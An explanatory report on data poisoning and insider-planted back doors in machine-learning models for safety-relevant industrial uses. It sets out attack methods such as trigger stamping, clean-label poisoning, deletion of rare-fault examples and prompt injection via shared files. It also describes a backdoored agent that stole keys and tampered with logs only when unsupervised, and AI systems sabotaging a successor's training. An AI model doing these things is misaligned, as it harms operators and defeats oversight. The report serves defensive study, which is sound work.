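# Data Poisoning and Insider Back Doors in AI for Safety-Relevant Uses

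## What are data poisoning and back doors, and what makes a use of AI safety-relevant?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering, adding or removing examples that a machine-learning model learns from, so that it learns something wrong. One possible result is a back door, which is behaviour the model learns to show only when the input contains a chosen word, pattern, object or signal, called the trigger. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. The first back door in an image classifier followed in 2017. Poisoning and back doors matter for physical safety because operators of plants and infrastructure use machine-learning models to monitor machines, plan maintenance and, in some cases, help control equipment.

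### How a model learns from examples

A developer writes the rules of an ordinary program, but for a machine-learning model the developer chooses only a general form with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training algorithm sets their values. A model can have anything from a few hundred to many billions of weights. The algorithm feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process with the next example. After enough repetitions, the model gives good answers on the examples and, if training went well, on new inputs that resemble them. Nobody writes down the rule the model learns. The weights encode whatever rule reduced the loss on the training examples, so someone who changes the examples can change the rule without changing the training code.

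Supervised training uses examples that each come with a correct answer, called a label. A photograph of a weld might be labeled "cracked" or "sound", and a set of engine readings might be labeled with the hours that remained until failure. Unsupervised training uses no human labels. For instance, an anomaly detector may learn from months of recordings of a plant in normal operation and then raise an alarm when measurements depart from that pattern. The term here also covers self-supervised training, in which the correct answer comes from the data itself, as when the algorithm hides the next word of a text and the model has to predict it.

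Developers use self-supervised training to build foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and that other people then adapt to many tasks. The first, broad stage of training is called pre-training. Fine-tuning comes later, in one or more much smaller stages, and trains the model further on examples selected for a particular job. As NIST points out, different organisations often carry out these stages, and much of the pre-training data comes from public internet sources. A firm that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own inspection photographs may know those photographs well but know almost nothing about the model's earlier training data.

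### The three aims of poisoning

The crudest aim is general degradation, which makes the model worse at everything or bad enough that people stop using it. NIST describes an early case in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam messages padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to reject legitimate messages. Such attacks usually show up in standard performance figures.

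A second kind of attacker wants the model to misjudge one or a few chosen inputs and behave normally on all others. NIST calls this targeted poisoning and describes it as notoriously hard to defend against, since mistakes on a few inputs barely change the model's average performance.

A back door extends the chosen error to any input that the attacker adds the trigger to, so the attacker does not need to know in advance which inputs will matter. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme that calls back doors "trojans", describes triggers ranging from a coloured polygon on a traffic sign to a short phrase in a text or a colour filter over a whole photograph. Some worked only in one position or one colour. In one object-detection test, the trigger made the model miss a single marked zebra while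 it still detected the rest of the herd. A person with access to the model's weights or design can also plant a back door directly, without poisoning any data. This is one reason the field pays so much attention to insiders, meaning people or automated agents with legitimate access.

In *AI Integrity*, a policy analysis of attacks on the most capable general-purpose models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use a coarser division between sabotage, which lowers a model's performance, and subversion, which makes the model advance the attacker's interests. They expect developers to catch sabotage fairly easily through performance monitoring, which fits NIST's view of general degradation. Monitoring is less reassuring where a model has to recognise rare events, because a detector can lose most of its ability to spot a once-a-decade fault with little change in its overall score.

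### Measuring a back door

Three figures describe the experiments, and an invented example illustrates them. Suppose a manufacturer trains a classifier on 10,000 photographs of welds, and an attacker has altered 100 of them by adding a small blue mark to pictures of cracked welds and changing their labels to "sound". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples altered, is 1%. The classifier correctly labels 970 of 1,000 new photographs without the mark, so its clean accuracy is 97%. When a tester adds the mark to 200 new photographs of cracked welds, the classifier labels 190 of them as sound, so the attack success rate is 95%. An acceptance test that used only ordinary photographs would measure only the clean accuracy.

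In published experiments, models with back doors perform well on clean data and usually misclassify inputs that contain the trigger. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) reports two filters, each with a different trigger that marks a message as legitimate. On clean mail, the first had a precision of 97.3% (the share of its positive calls that were right) and a recall of 92.9% (the share of actual positives it caught), and the second scored 94.9% on both. These figures would satisfy a user who didn't know about the back door. The attack success rates were 100% and 99.36%. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues trained 90 versions of a network that reads handwritten digits, each with a single-pixel trigger that made it take one digit for another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17% higher than that of an untampered network, and in some versions slightly lower. With the trigger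 present, the attack failed in no more than 0.09% of cases. As the share of poisoned images rose, the back door became more reliable but errors on clean images became more frequent, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to alter few examples.

The attack success rate can overstate how well a back door works. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) measures it with a copy of the test set in which every image carries the trigger and the attacker's label. If such a copy includes images that already belonged to the attacker's class, classifying them correctly counts as a successful attack. With ten equally common classes, a model with no back door would score around 10%. For a safety assessment, how often the trigger hides a real hazard usually matters more than the broader published rate, which is why the weld example above counts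 only cracked welds.

### Attacks on a finished model

Poisoning changes the model before the harmful input arrives. Other attacks leave the model unchanged and manipulate its inputs. An attacker can alter an input slightly so that an uncompromised model misreads it; NIST cites stop signs that image classifiers mistook for speed-limit signs. An attacker can also falsify a sensor signal, in which case the model may give a correct answer to a false measurement. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model processes, and the model follows them because it receives instructions and data through the same channel. Replacing the model with one trained on trustworthy data removes the poisoning but does not correct a falsified sensor signal.

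NIST observes that a back door is the only attack in the research literature that requires control over both the training data and the later input, since somebody has to show the model the trigger. But the attacker does not always need to control the input, so keeping a plant closed offers only limited reassurance. Reese and colleagues describe "semantic" back doors, whose trigger is a feature that occurs naturally in the scene, such as a red car. The attacker can wait for that feature to appear instead of placing something in front of the camera.

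In practice, back doors are hard to distinguish from other faults. Reese and colleagues report that their detection teams kept flagging networks that were just badly trained, and that a model with a back door can behave much like a clean model given an input crafted to fool it. They also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from untampered data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can potentially exploit these shortcuts too. An odd reaction to a particular pattern is therefore a reason to investigate the model and restrict its use, but on its own it is weak evidence of tampering.

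### Safety-relevant uses, and the path from sensor to action

A use of AI is safety-relevant when a wrong output can contribute to injury, fire, the release of a dangerous substance or structural failure. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency published with eight other agencies from seven countries, uses "safety" in this physical sense throughout. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. In much writing about chatbots, a "safe" model is instead one that declines harmful requests.

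European Union law makes a similar distinction. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or to property, or whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of such things as performance optimisation, convenience or quality control do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A camera sold for quality control would therefore seem to count if it is the last check on a pressure vessel, because its failure could endanger people. According to the European Parliament, the duties for AI systems embedded in products as safety components apply from 2 August 2028.

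In a pump that moves a flammable liquid, a worn bearing can overheat or damage the shaft seal, and the liquid can then leak and ignite. Wear also changes how the pump vibrates, and the operator can measure that change well before a leak.

| Step | In the pump | What comes from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | The bearing housing vibrates differently as the bearing wears | Nothing |
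| Sensor | An accelerometer turns the motion into a voltage | Usually nothing |
| Signal processing | Electronics digitise the voltage; software filters it and splits it into frequencies | Often the scaling, which depends on the range of past readings |
| Model | A trained model turns the frequencies into a fault score | The weights, and so the meaning of the score |
| Alarm or control action | Above a threshold, the system alerts an operator or stops the pump | Often the threshold |

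Poisoned data can do harm outside the model's weights too. If the threshold is based on past recordings, someone can raise it by doctoring them, and a correctly computed score will no longer set off the alarm. The accelerometer still works, so a technician who tests it will find no fault.

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assume an architecture in which data from daily operation, including sensor readings, are also used for periodic fine-tuning. Plants age and processes shift, so a detector that is never retrained grows steadily less accurate. But with retraining, a false signal that deceives the model when it arrives can also change what the model classifies as normal if it enters the training data. NIST cites research on this weakness in detectors that guard industrial control systems.

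How much a wrong score matters depends on how the score is used. CISA lists models at nearly every level of a plant. Some modern controllers run small trained models that help keep equipment in a known safe state, so the output can act on the machine directly. One level up, models look for early signs of faults and alert operators. Higher still, they predict maintenance needs from months of stored data, where an error may take weeks to have any effect and people have more chances to notice it. Large language models are mostly used in the business network above these levels, and CISA says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". False alarms matter as well as missed faults, because CISA says they distract operators and can lead to further human error.

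### Integrity as a security aim

Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means keeping secrets from people who should not have them, availability means keeping a system running when someone needs it, and integrity means keeping data and systems authentic and free of unauthorised changes. Each can fail without the others. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality but does not make the model less reliable. A poisoned bearing monitor can remain secret and run without interruption while missing the fault it is meant to detect. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three for advanced AI, partly because companies lose revenue as soon as a system goes down and so already have a reason to protect availability.

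NIST's terms can confuse a plant engineer. NIST classes general degradation as an availability problem, because a model nobody can rely on is effectively unavailable, and it classes back doors and errors an attacker chooses as integrity problems. Most people in a plant would call a monitor available if it still runs, even when its answers have gotten worse, and its uptime record won't show the degradation.

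Integrity is harder to check in a learned model than in a program. When someone changes a program, a colleague can compare the old and new versions line by line and read the altered rule. A malicious change to code can be subtle, but the reviewer knows what kind of thing to look for. In a learned model, training spreads the influence of each example over many weights, and no individual weight encodes a rule such as "ignore cracks when there is a blue mark". Retraining on honest data also changes the weights, so a difference between two versions doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. A cryptographic checksum, the usual tool for verifying files, can show that nobody has altered the weights since training ended, but it will also match if the training data were poisoned.

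That leaves testing, but a test can reveal a back door only if it includes the trigger or something close to it. The alternative is to look inside the model to work out how it reaches its answers. CISA considers it an open question whether today's tools for explaining models are adequate for industrial settings.

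## Where in development can an insider act, and has it happened?

An insider can act at any step from the first recording to the released model, but the steps differ in how many people have access and how much evidence a change leaves. The table shows a typical arrangement in order of development. In a small firm, one data engineer may hold most of these roles.

| Step | Who typically has access | What an insider could alter | Trace |
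|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Plant technicians, data engineers, suppliers | Which recordings or sources go in | Mismatch with the original records, if someone kept them |
| Labelling | Annotators, often contractors | Labels, or the instructions for assigning them | Disagreement between annotators who labelled the same item |
| Cleaning and filtering | Data engineers | The rules for what to discard | A changed rule in the version history |
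| Pre-training data | The developer's data team; indirectly, anyone who publishes online | Added documents | A few documents among billions |
| Fine-tuning data | A small team, its contractors, and models that write examples | Added or rewritten examples | Sometimes a readable trigger, sometimes nothing a reader would notice |
| Training code | Engineers, researchers, interns, coding agents | How the program loads data and adjusts weights | Version history; slow or failed training |
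| Stored weights | Infrastructure staff | Individual weights, or the whole file | A checksum that no longer matches |
| Test sets | Evaluation staff, sometimes the training team itself | Which cases the model has to pass | Very little, since a missing test never fails |
| Release | Release managers, executives | Which version goes out, and with what settings | Approval records; differences from the tested version |

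### From the first recording to release

Data collection in a plant begins with the sensors and the database that stores their readings. Whoever chooses which months count as normal operation decides what an anomaly detector will later accept. That person could choose months when a pump's bearing was already worn, without falsifying any readings. Only the maintenance records would show the wear, and the data team may have no reason to check them.

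Developers often rely on people they have never met to label data. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats these annotators as part of the insider threat. The usual methods for combining several people's labels assume that the workers are reliable, and a malicious annotator who mixes wrong labels with many correct ones is hard to spot. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable, and infers that a coordinated 3% to 5% of annotators could change how a model behaves. That inference is shaky because the unreliable workers were not necessarily malicious, and careless errors tend to be scattered rather than coordinated towards one result. The research is better evidence of how much ordinary bad labelling a coordinated group could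 hide in.

An insider who controls the data filters can help poison a model without touching the training set. Banerjee and Aarne describe attacks in which someone replaces a filter with a less accurate one or corrupts the data the filter learned from. Poisoned data from an outside accomplice can then pass through a filter that appears to be working.

Banerjee and Aarne consider crude tampering with stored weights fairly easy to catch. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise causes a sudden rise in the loss, which developers record throughout training. But both are examples of sabotage, and the loss record might not reveal a careful edit that plants a back door. It also might not reveal that someone swapped the whole file for a version trained separately, which worries Banerjee and Aarne more. A checksum exposes either change if someone recorded it for the legitimate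 version and compares it later. This check is much harder during training, because the weights change constantly, leaving no fixed version for comparison.

An insider may not need to alter the model at release. Operators usually give a language model standing instructions before each conversation, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that a tampered version of those instructions could contain the trigger for a back door planted earlier. Comparing the model's weights with the approved version would show no difference.

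### What an insider has that an outsider lacks

An outsider who wants to poison a foundation model can publish text on the open web, but can't control whether the text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it has the intended effect.

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much difference the filters make. Earlier experiments had planted back doors in language models of up to 13 billion weights with just 250 documents. These averaged 1,150 tokens each (a token is a word or a fragment of one), or about 287,000 tokens in total. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much, or roughly 250,000 documents. That is still only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a very large model, and they conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let enough poison through. An insider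 who knew what the filter misses might need only the original 250 documents. Both conclusions depend on 250 documents still being enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiments.

Most fine-tuning data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs internal access to alter it. (One exception is user feedback, since some developers train on users' ratings.) Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than web text, because they expect attackers on the open web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. A crude back door is still visible at this stage, because the trigger appears in the examples as plain text. But in Phantom Transfer, an experiment Banerjee and Aarne cite, a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even though it had been told exactly how the attack worked, and a human reviewer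 might do no better.

Insiders can also know, and sometimes decide, what the tests contain. In a scenario Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, a back door in a coding agent needs two triggers at once, and the attackers choose one of them because it would not appear in the developer's own evaluations. A member of the evaluation team can check what those evaluations contain, which an outsider would have to guess. In the invented weld example, anyone who knew that the acceptance test used only ordinary photographs would know that the blue mark would go unnoticed.

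### Staff, executives and automated agents

Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, although the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. Besides recruitment, they list ideology and personal grievance as motives. Hershkovitz expects that aggrieved staff will tend to insert conspicuous errors, while recruited staff will tend to plant subtle faults meant to last. If that is right, the insiders who get caught will mostly be aggrieved staff, and public cases will be poor evidence of how common recruited insiders are.

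Fear of prosecution deters some people, but the law is partly unsettled. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as they know, nobody has tested in court whether that act covers an employee who subverts a model using authorized access.

Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because they can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents for power without accountability. The Volkswagen case is the closest parallel to a back door, since the cars' software recognised official emissions tests and kept emissions within the limits only during those tests. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly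 on the data and weights, and their actions attract less notice than an executive's would.

Automated agents can become insiders in more than one way. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an AI system that has developed unintended goals could tamper with the training of its successor. They judged that the models available when they wrote probably could not do this, but expected that to change in the near future. Hershkovitz raises a simpler danger, which is that an agent with constant access to internal data is useful to anyone who compromises it, even if the agent has no such goals. Reese and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on coding assistants, in which an outsider hides instructions in a configuration file that programmers share. The assistant then produces insecure code for people who use the file. The outsider needs no account at the company because the assistant works with its user's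 access.

The amount of work developers hand to such agents has grown quickly. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports from major technology companies that AI generates 25% to 30% of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and covers merged code in general, so it doesn't show how much of the training code Claude wrote or how closely people reviewed it. Still, a company would consider an employee who wrote four-fifths of its code an insider with exceptional reach, and the same reasoning applies to an agent.

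An agent can leave a more detailed log of its actions than most employees do, but the log helps only if the agent can't alter it. Reese and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which an agent with a back door first estimated whether a person was supervising it. It stole private keys and tampered with the logs only when it concluded that nobody was.

### The public record, case by case

The best-known allegation of insider sabotage concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company claims that a doctoral intern tampered with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance dismissed him in August and later asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public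 apology.

The scale of the damage is disputed. Fortune (2024) relayed social media posts about a trainee who injected code and altered parameters on a group of computers used for training. Other posts claimed the incident affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated in a statement reported in TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), but the tampering wasted significant resources, according to an internal disciplinary notice quoted by the South China Morning Post. The evidence comes almost entirely from one side. The lawsuit's claims are not court findings, and Insurance Journal (2024) took its account of the lawsuit from the state-owned *Legal Weekly*.

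If ByteDance's account is true, an intern had enough access to training code to disrupt a project over two months. The case also fits Hershkovitz's description of the aggrieved insider, whose damage is conspicuous. But it did not involve a back door, and none of these reports mentions poisoned data. ByteDance said its official projects were unaffected. Attacks of this general kind slow development by introducing faults into the training infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne call them quite plausible but leave them outside the scope of their analysis.

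The reported back door in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, involves an outsider. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published a collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, in a public code repository. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that a prompt mentioning Pliny made R1 drop its restrictions while it was offline. It concludes that DeepSeek had trained the model on text from the repository, and connects the case to a July 2024 prediction that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models.

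The conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator infer what was in the training data from how the model responded, and they offer neither confirmation from DeepSeek nor a controlled test. R1 might have complied with a similar request that didn't mention Pliny, or it might have learned about him from ordinary articles and discussions. Testers could check the first possibility by varying the name in the prompt. The second is harder to rule out, because testers would have to compare R1 with a version trained without the repository. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless state as fact that Pliny successfully put a back door in the model.

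The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports a similar episode with Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pliny claimed to have broken the model's restrictions with text he had placed online months earlier. By his own account, the model found that text through its search tool while it was answering. That is prompt injection, although some observers called it poisoning. The route matters because retraining Qwen on clean data would not have prevented the attack.

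The better-documented insider cases concern theft and spying. A US federal jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential information about AI for the benefit of China. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer who had joined the company in 2025, according to Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026). The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) describes a criminal complaint alleging that he hid a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source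 code or customer data.

Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) see the case as a reason to limit employees' access to sensitive information. Reese and colleagues argue more broadly from earlier thefts that insiders are uniquely equipped to compromise models. The thefts only partly support this. They show that trusted staff do abuse their access, but not that those particular people could have tampered with a model. Stealing documents requires permission to read them, while poisoning a model requires permission to change its data, code or weights, and a company can grant one without the other.

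Hershkovitz presents four real-world cases of data poisoning, and none of them involves an insider. In 2016, Twitter users fed offensive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The second case is the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked sites that has placed more than 1,900 links in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. The links are well documented, but their effect on models is harder to establish because a chatbot that repeats the network's claims may have found them through a live search. The other two cases are research demonstrations, and neither is evidence that anyone has attacked a working system with the method it describes. One showed how an attacker could get false text into training sets built from Wikipedia and other web sources. The other used a set of patient records to show that poisoned data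 could corrupt a model's recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

### Is it already happening?

Two assessments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", while Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI systems are already occurring.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each term covers. "Hidden trigger" is the narrower term and means a back door that someone has deliberately planted. An attack on integrity, as Banerjee and Aarne use the word, may involve no trigger. By that wider definition, Reese and colleagues report attacks too. They mention attempts to shift what Gmail's spam filter classifies as spam, and models in a public repository that carried malicious code.

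Banerjee and Aarne rest their claim on the example of DeepSeek R1. If the planted text taught R1 to drop its restrictions in response to a particular prompt, then a widely used model had a hidden trigger, and the statement by Reese and colleagues is wrong. Their chapter on threats does not discuss the case. On the evidence published so far, R1 is a possible but unconfirmed example of a back door outside the laboratory. There is even less evidence of back doors planted by insiders. None of the cases that Reese and colleagues describe, and none in Hershkovitz's memorandum, involves an employee who planted a back door in a model.

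How reassuring this is depends on how likely a search would be to find a back door if one existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor gives a model a 10% chance of having a back door, then runs a test that catches 30% of back doors and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7%. A test that caught 95% would lower it to about 0.6%. Available methods for checking finished models are often closer to the weaker test, and Hershkovitz reports that many detectors do only slightly better than chance when less than 1% of the training data is poisoned.

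The searches have also covered only some of the places where a back door could be. Reese and colleagues ran their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no sign of coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. But an insider at a plant or its supplier would be working on a model that the manufacturer trained on its own sensor data, and such a model would not normally appear in a public repository.

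Companies that find tampering may not announce it. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but did not comment publicly until October, after reports had spread on social media.

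## How do altered labels and examples plant a back door?

To plant a back door through data, an attacker alters some of the training examples, and the developer's own training algorithm then produces the back door. In an invented example, an engineer trains a classifier to monitor a pump, using 10,000 windows (short stretches of vibration recording), each labeled "healthy" or "faulty". An insider picks 50 windows recorded on worn bearings, adds a faint tone to each, and changes their labels to "healthy". The tone is the trigger, and the poisoning rate is 0.5%.

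### One objective with two parts

Training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss over all 10,000 windows. Once some windows carry the trigger, that average is a weighted sum of two others:

*total loss = (1 − p) × clean loss + p × triggered loss*

The weight p is the poisoning rate, here 0.005. The clean loss is the average loss over the 9,950 untouched windows. The triggered loss is the average over the 50 altered windows, and it is low when the model gives them the attacker's label. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) defines back-door training similarly, as minimizing loss over a clean subset and a poisoned subset together.

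Even a weight of 0.005 matters once the model has nearly learned to identify the true condition of the bearings. Suppose the model has not yet learned to use the tone and assigns a probability of 98% to the true condition of every bearing. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. Each clean window then has a loss of 0.02, while each altered window, whose recorded label is false, has a loss of 3.9. The 50 altered windows account for almost half of the average loss of 0.04. Further training on clean windows can reduce the loss only slightly, so the largest improvement left is to learn that the tone means "healthy".

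Learning this doesn't increase the loss on the clean windows if none of them contains the tone. In the simplest possible model, the fault score is a × (bearing vibration) + b × (strength of the tone). The tone has zero strength in every clean window, so b has no effect on the clean loss, and training can make b as negative as it needs to be to fit the altered windows. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a more general version. If the honest data leave some feature unused and the trigger uses it, enough altered examples will plant a back door with high probability while the model stays accurate on clean inputs. They describe the result as "learning two classifiers in one". They also proved that this kind of attack can't succeed on some learning problems, because those problems leave no spare capacity for a second classifier. Large neural networks usually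 have plenty of spare capacity.

*BadNets* explains its digit-reading network in a similar way. One network could read the digit, a second could look for the trigger, and a final layer could choose between their answers. The user specifies the design, so the attacker can't add a second network, but training produced something similar inside the single network, where some first-layer filters appeared to respond only to the trigger.

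Real vibration signals are noisy, so a clean window will contain a little of almost any tone. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a noisy case exactly for a single artificial neuron and two equally common classes. They found that the loss of clean accuracy grows only with the square of the poisoned fraction, so halving the fraction cuts the loss to about a quarter. Larger effects, in direct proportion to the fraction, are equal and opposite in the two classes and cancel in the average. Measuring accuracy separately for healthy and faulty windows would keep these effects from cancelling, but at a poisoning rate of 0.5% they might be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

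### What the attacker has to control

The insider in the pump example could edit both the recordings and the labels. Many people who handle training data can change only one of the two, which limits the attacks they can carry out.

| Attack | Control of labels | Control of recordings or images | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping labels at random | Needed | Not needed | The model gets worse in general |
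| Relabelling borderline cases | Needed | Not needed | The line between classes moves for every input |
| Relabelling examples that share a natural feature | Needed | Not needed | A back door whose trigger occurs naturally |
| Adding a trigger and changing the label | Needed | Needed | A back door |
| Clean-label poisoning | Not needed | Needed | One misjudged input, or a back door |
| Selective deletion | Not needed | Permission to remove is enough | A blind spot for the deleted cases |

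An annotator who can't alter the recordings could still create a back door with a natural trigger, for instance by labeling every faulty window as healthy when the pump was running at one unusual speed. The model might then treat that speed as a sign of health. A technician who supplies recordings but doesn't label them would need a clean-label attack. Guides group these attacks differently. NIST lists clean-label poisoning, clean-label back doors, back-door poisoning and targeted poisoning separately, while Kiribuchi and colleagues put them all under data poisoning because they classify attacks by technique.

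*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares random label flipping with a triggered attack under the same conditions. Khan and Abusaqer trained three simple kinds of classifier on 8,000 small images, either handwritten digits or items of clothing, and altered 5%, 10% or 20% of them. To plant the back door, they stamped a white square in the corner of each chosen image and labeled them all as the same class.

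Label flipping clearly lowered ordinary test accuracy for two of the three classifiers. With 20% of the digit labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%, probably because scattered errors tend to cancel in the vote. But the random forest was no better protected against the back door. The attack succeeded on every triggered digit image at all three poisoning rates, while clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. Across all classifiers and both datasets, the attack succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of triggered images. So a model's tolerance of careless labelling is not evidence that it will resist a back door.

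The study is small, with one random seed and classifiers much simpler than modern networks. Even its lowest poisoning rate meant 400 altered images, so it can't show how few would have been enough.

### From BadNets to correct labels

Khan and Abusaqer imitated the 2017 attack described in *BadNets*, in which the attacker copies randomly chosen training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them false labels and puts them back in the training set. In the digit images, the trigger was in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in clean images. In a harder version, the trigger made the network classify every digit as the next one up. The network gave the attacker's chosen label on more than 99% of triggered images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the untampered network.

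The researchers then used photographs of US traffic signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The three resulting networks classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the original network and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the networks with back doors. But the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, down from 88.3%. A buyer who checked each class separately would have had reason to investigate. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow sticky note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

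The attacker in *BadNets* runs the whole training process, and in some of the digit experiments the researchers had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) later showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that altered data alone can be enough to plant a back door. They reproduced the attack on a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, using an ordinary training procedure and only 75 altered images.

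These attacks share a weakness, since anyone who looks at an altered image can see that its label is wrong. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses no false labels. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular photo of a fish as a dog. The attacker slightly alters a photo of a dog so that people still see a dog, but the network's internal representation of it closely matches that of the fish. An honest annotator labels the altered photo "dog". When the model learns to classify that photo as a dog, it also learns to classify the fish as a dog, because it represents the two images so similarly.

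When only the network's last layer was trained, the attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials with one such image among about 1,800, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Shafahi and colleagues explain that this network had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 examples, so it was certain to fit every example, including the poisoned one. The attack became much harder when they trained all the layers. A single image no longer moved the boundary between the classes, and 50 images gave success rates of up to 60%. That network started from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) later reported the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from random starting weights.

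The attack by Shafahi and colleagues affects one chosen input and uses no trigger. Turner and colleagues first tried to plant a clean-label back door by adding a trigger only to images that already belonged to the attacker's class, so that every label was correct. This attempt failed. Even with a quarter of the class altered, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise a bird, for example, without the trigger, so learning the trigger would have done little to improve its accuracy in training.

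Turner and colleagues solved this by making small changes to the poisoned images that confused the network but left the subject clear to a person. The trigger then became the easiest way to get the right answer. With 75 such images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. A fainter trigger needed about 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set, and accuracy on images without the trigger did not noticeably change. To check their explanation, they removed the trigger from the poisoned images during training. The network's loss on these images stayed high, which means it had been relying on the trigger and had not learned to recognise the subject.

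Later results suggest that clean-label back doors are less dependable than these figures imply. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested a defence against two of them. With a tenth of the attacker's class poisoned, the two attacks succeeded only 48% and 2% of the time, so the researchers had to poison half of the class to make them strong enough for the test. A correct label makes an altered example harder to spot, but the attacker may have to alter many more examples.

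### Deleting rare faults

Deleting training examples leaves no altered ones to find. Suppose 30 of the 10,000 pump windows come from a rare lubrication failure, and someone removes all 30. Training no longer penalises the model for calling this failure healthy. The model might still catch the failure if it resembles another fault, but nothing in training ensures that. Deletion creates no hidden trigger, so the attacker has to wait for the failure or cause it.

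If a test set of 2,000 windows includes six from the same failure, missing all six would lower accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, which few people would investigate. If the same person also removes those six windows, accuracy doesn't drop at all. Inspecting every remaining window wouldn't reveal the deletion. Someone would have to compare the number of examples of each fault with an independent source, such as the maintenance log. The deletion can also look innocent, because engineers routinely discard unusual readings when they clean data, and rare faults produce unusual readings.

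### How many altered examples are enough?

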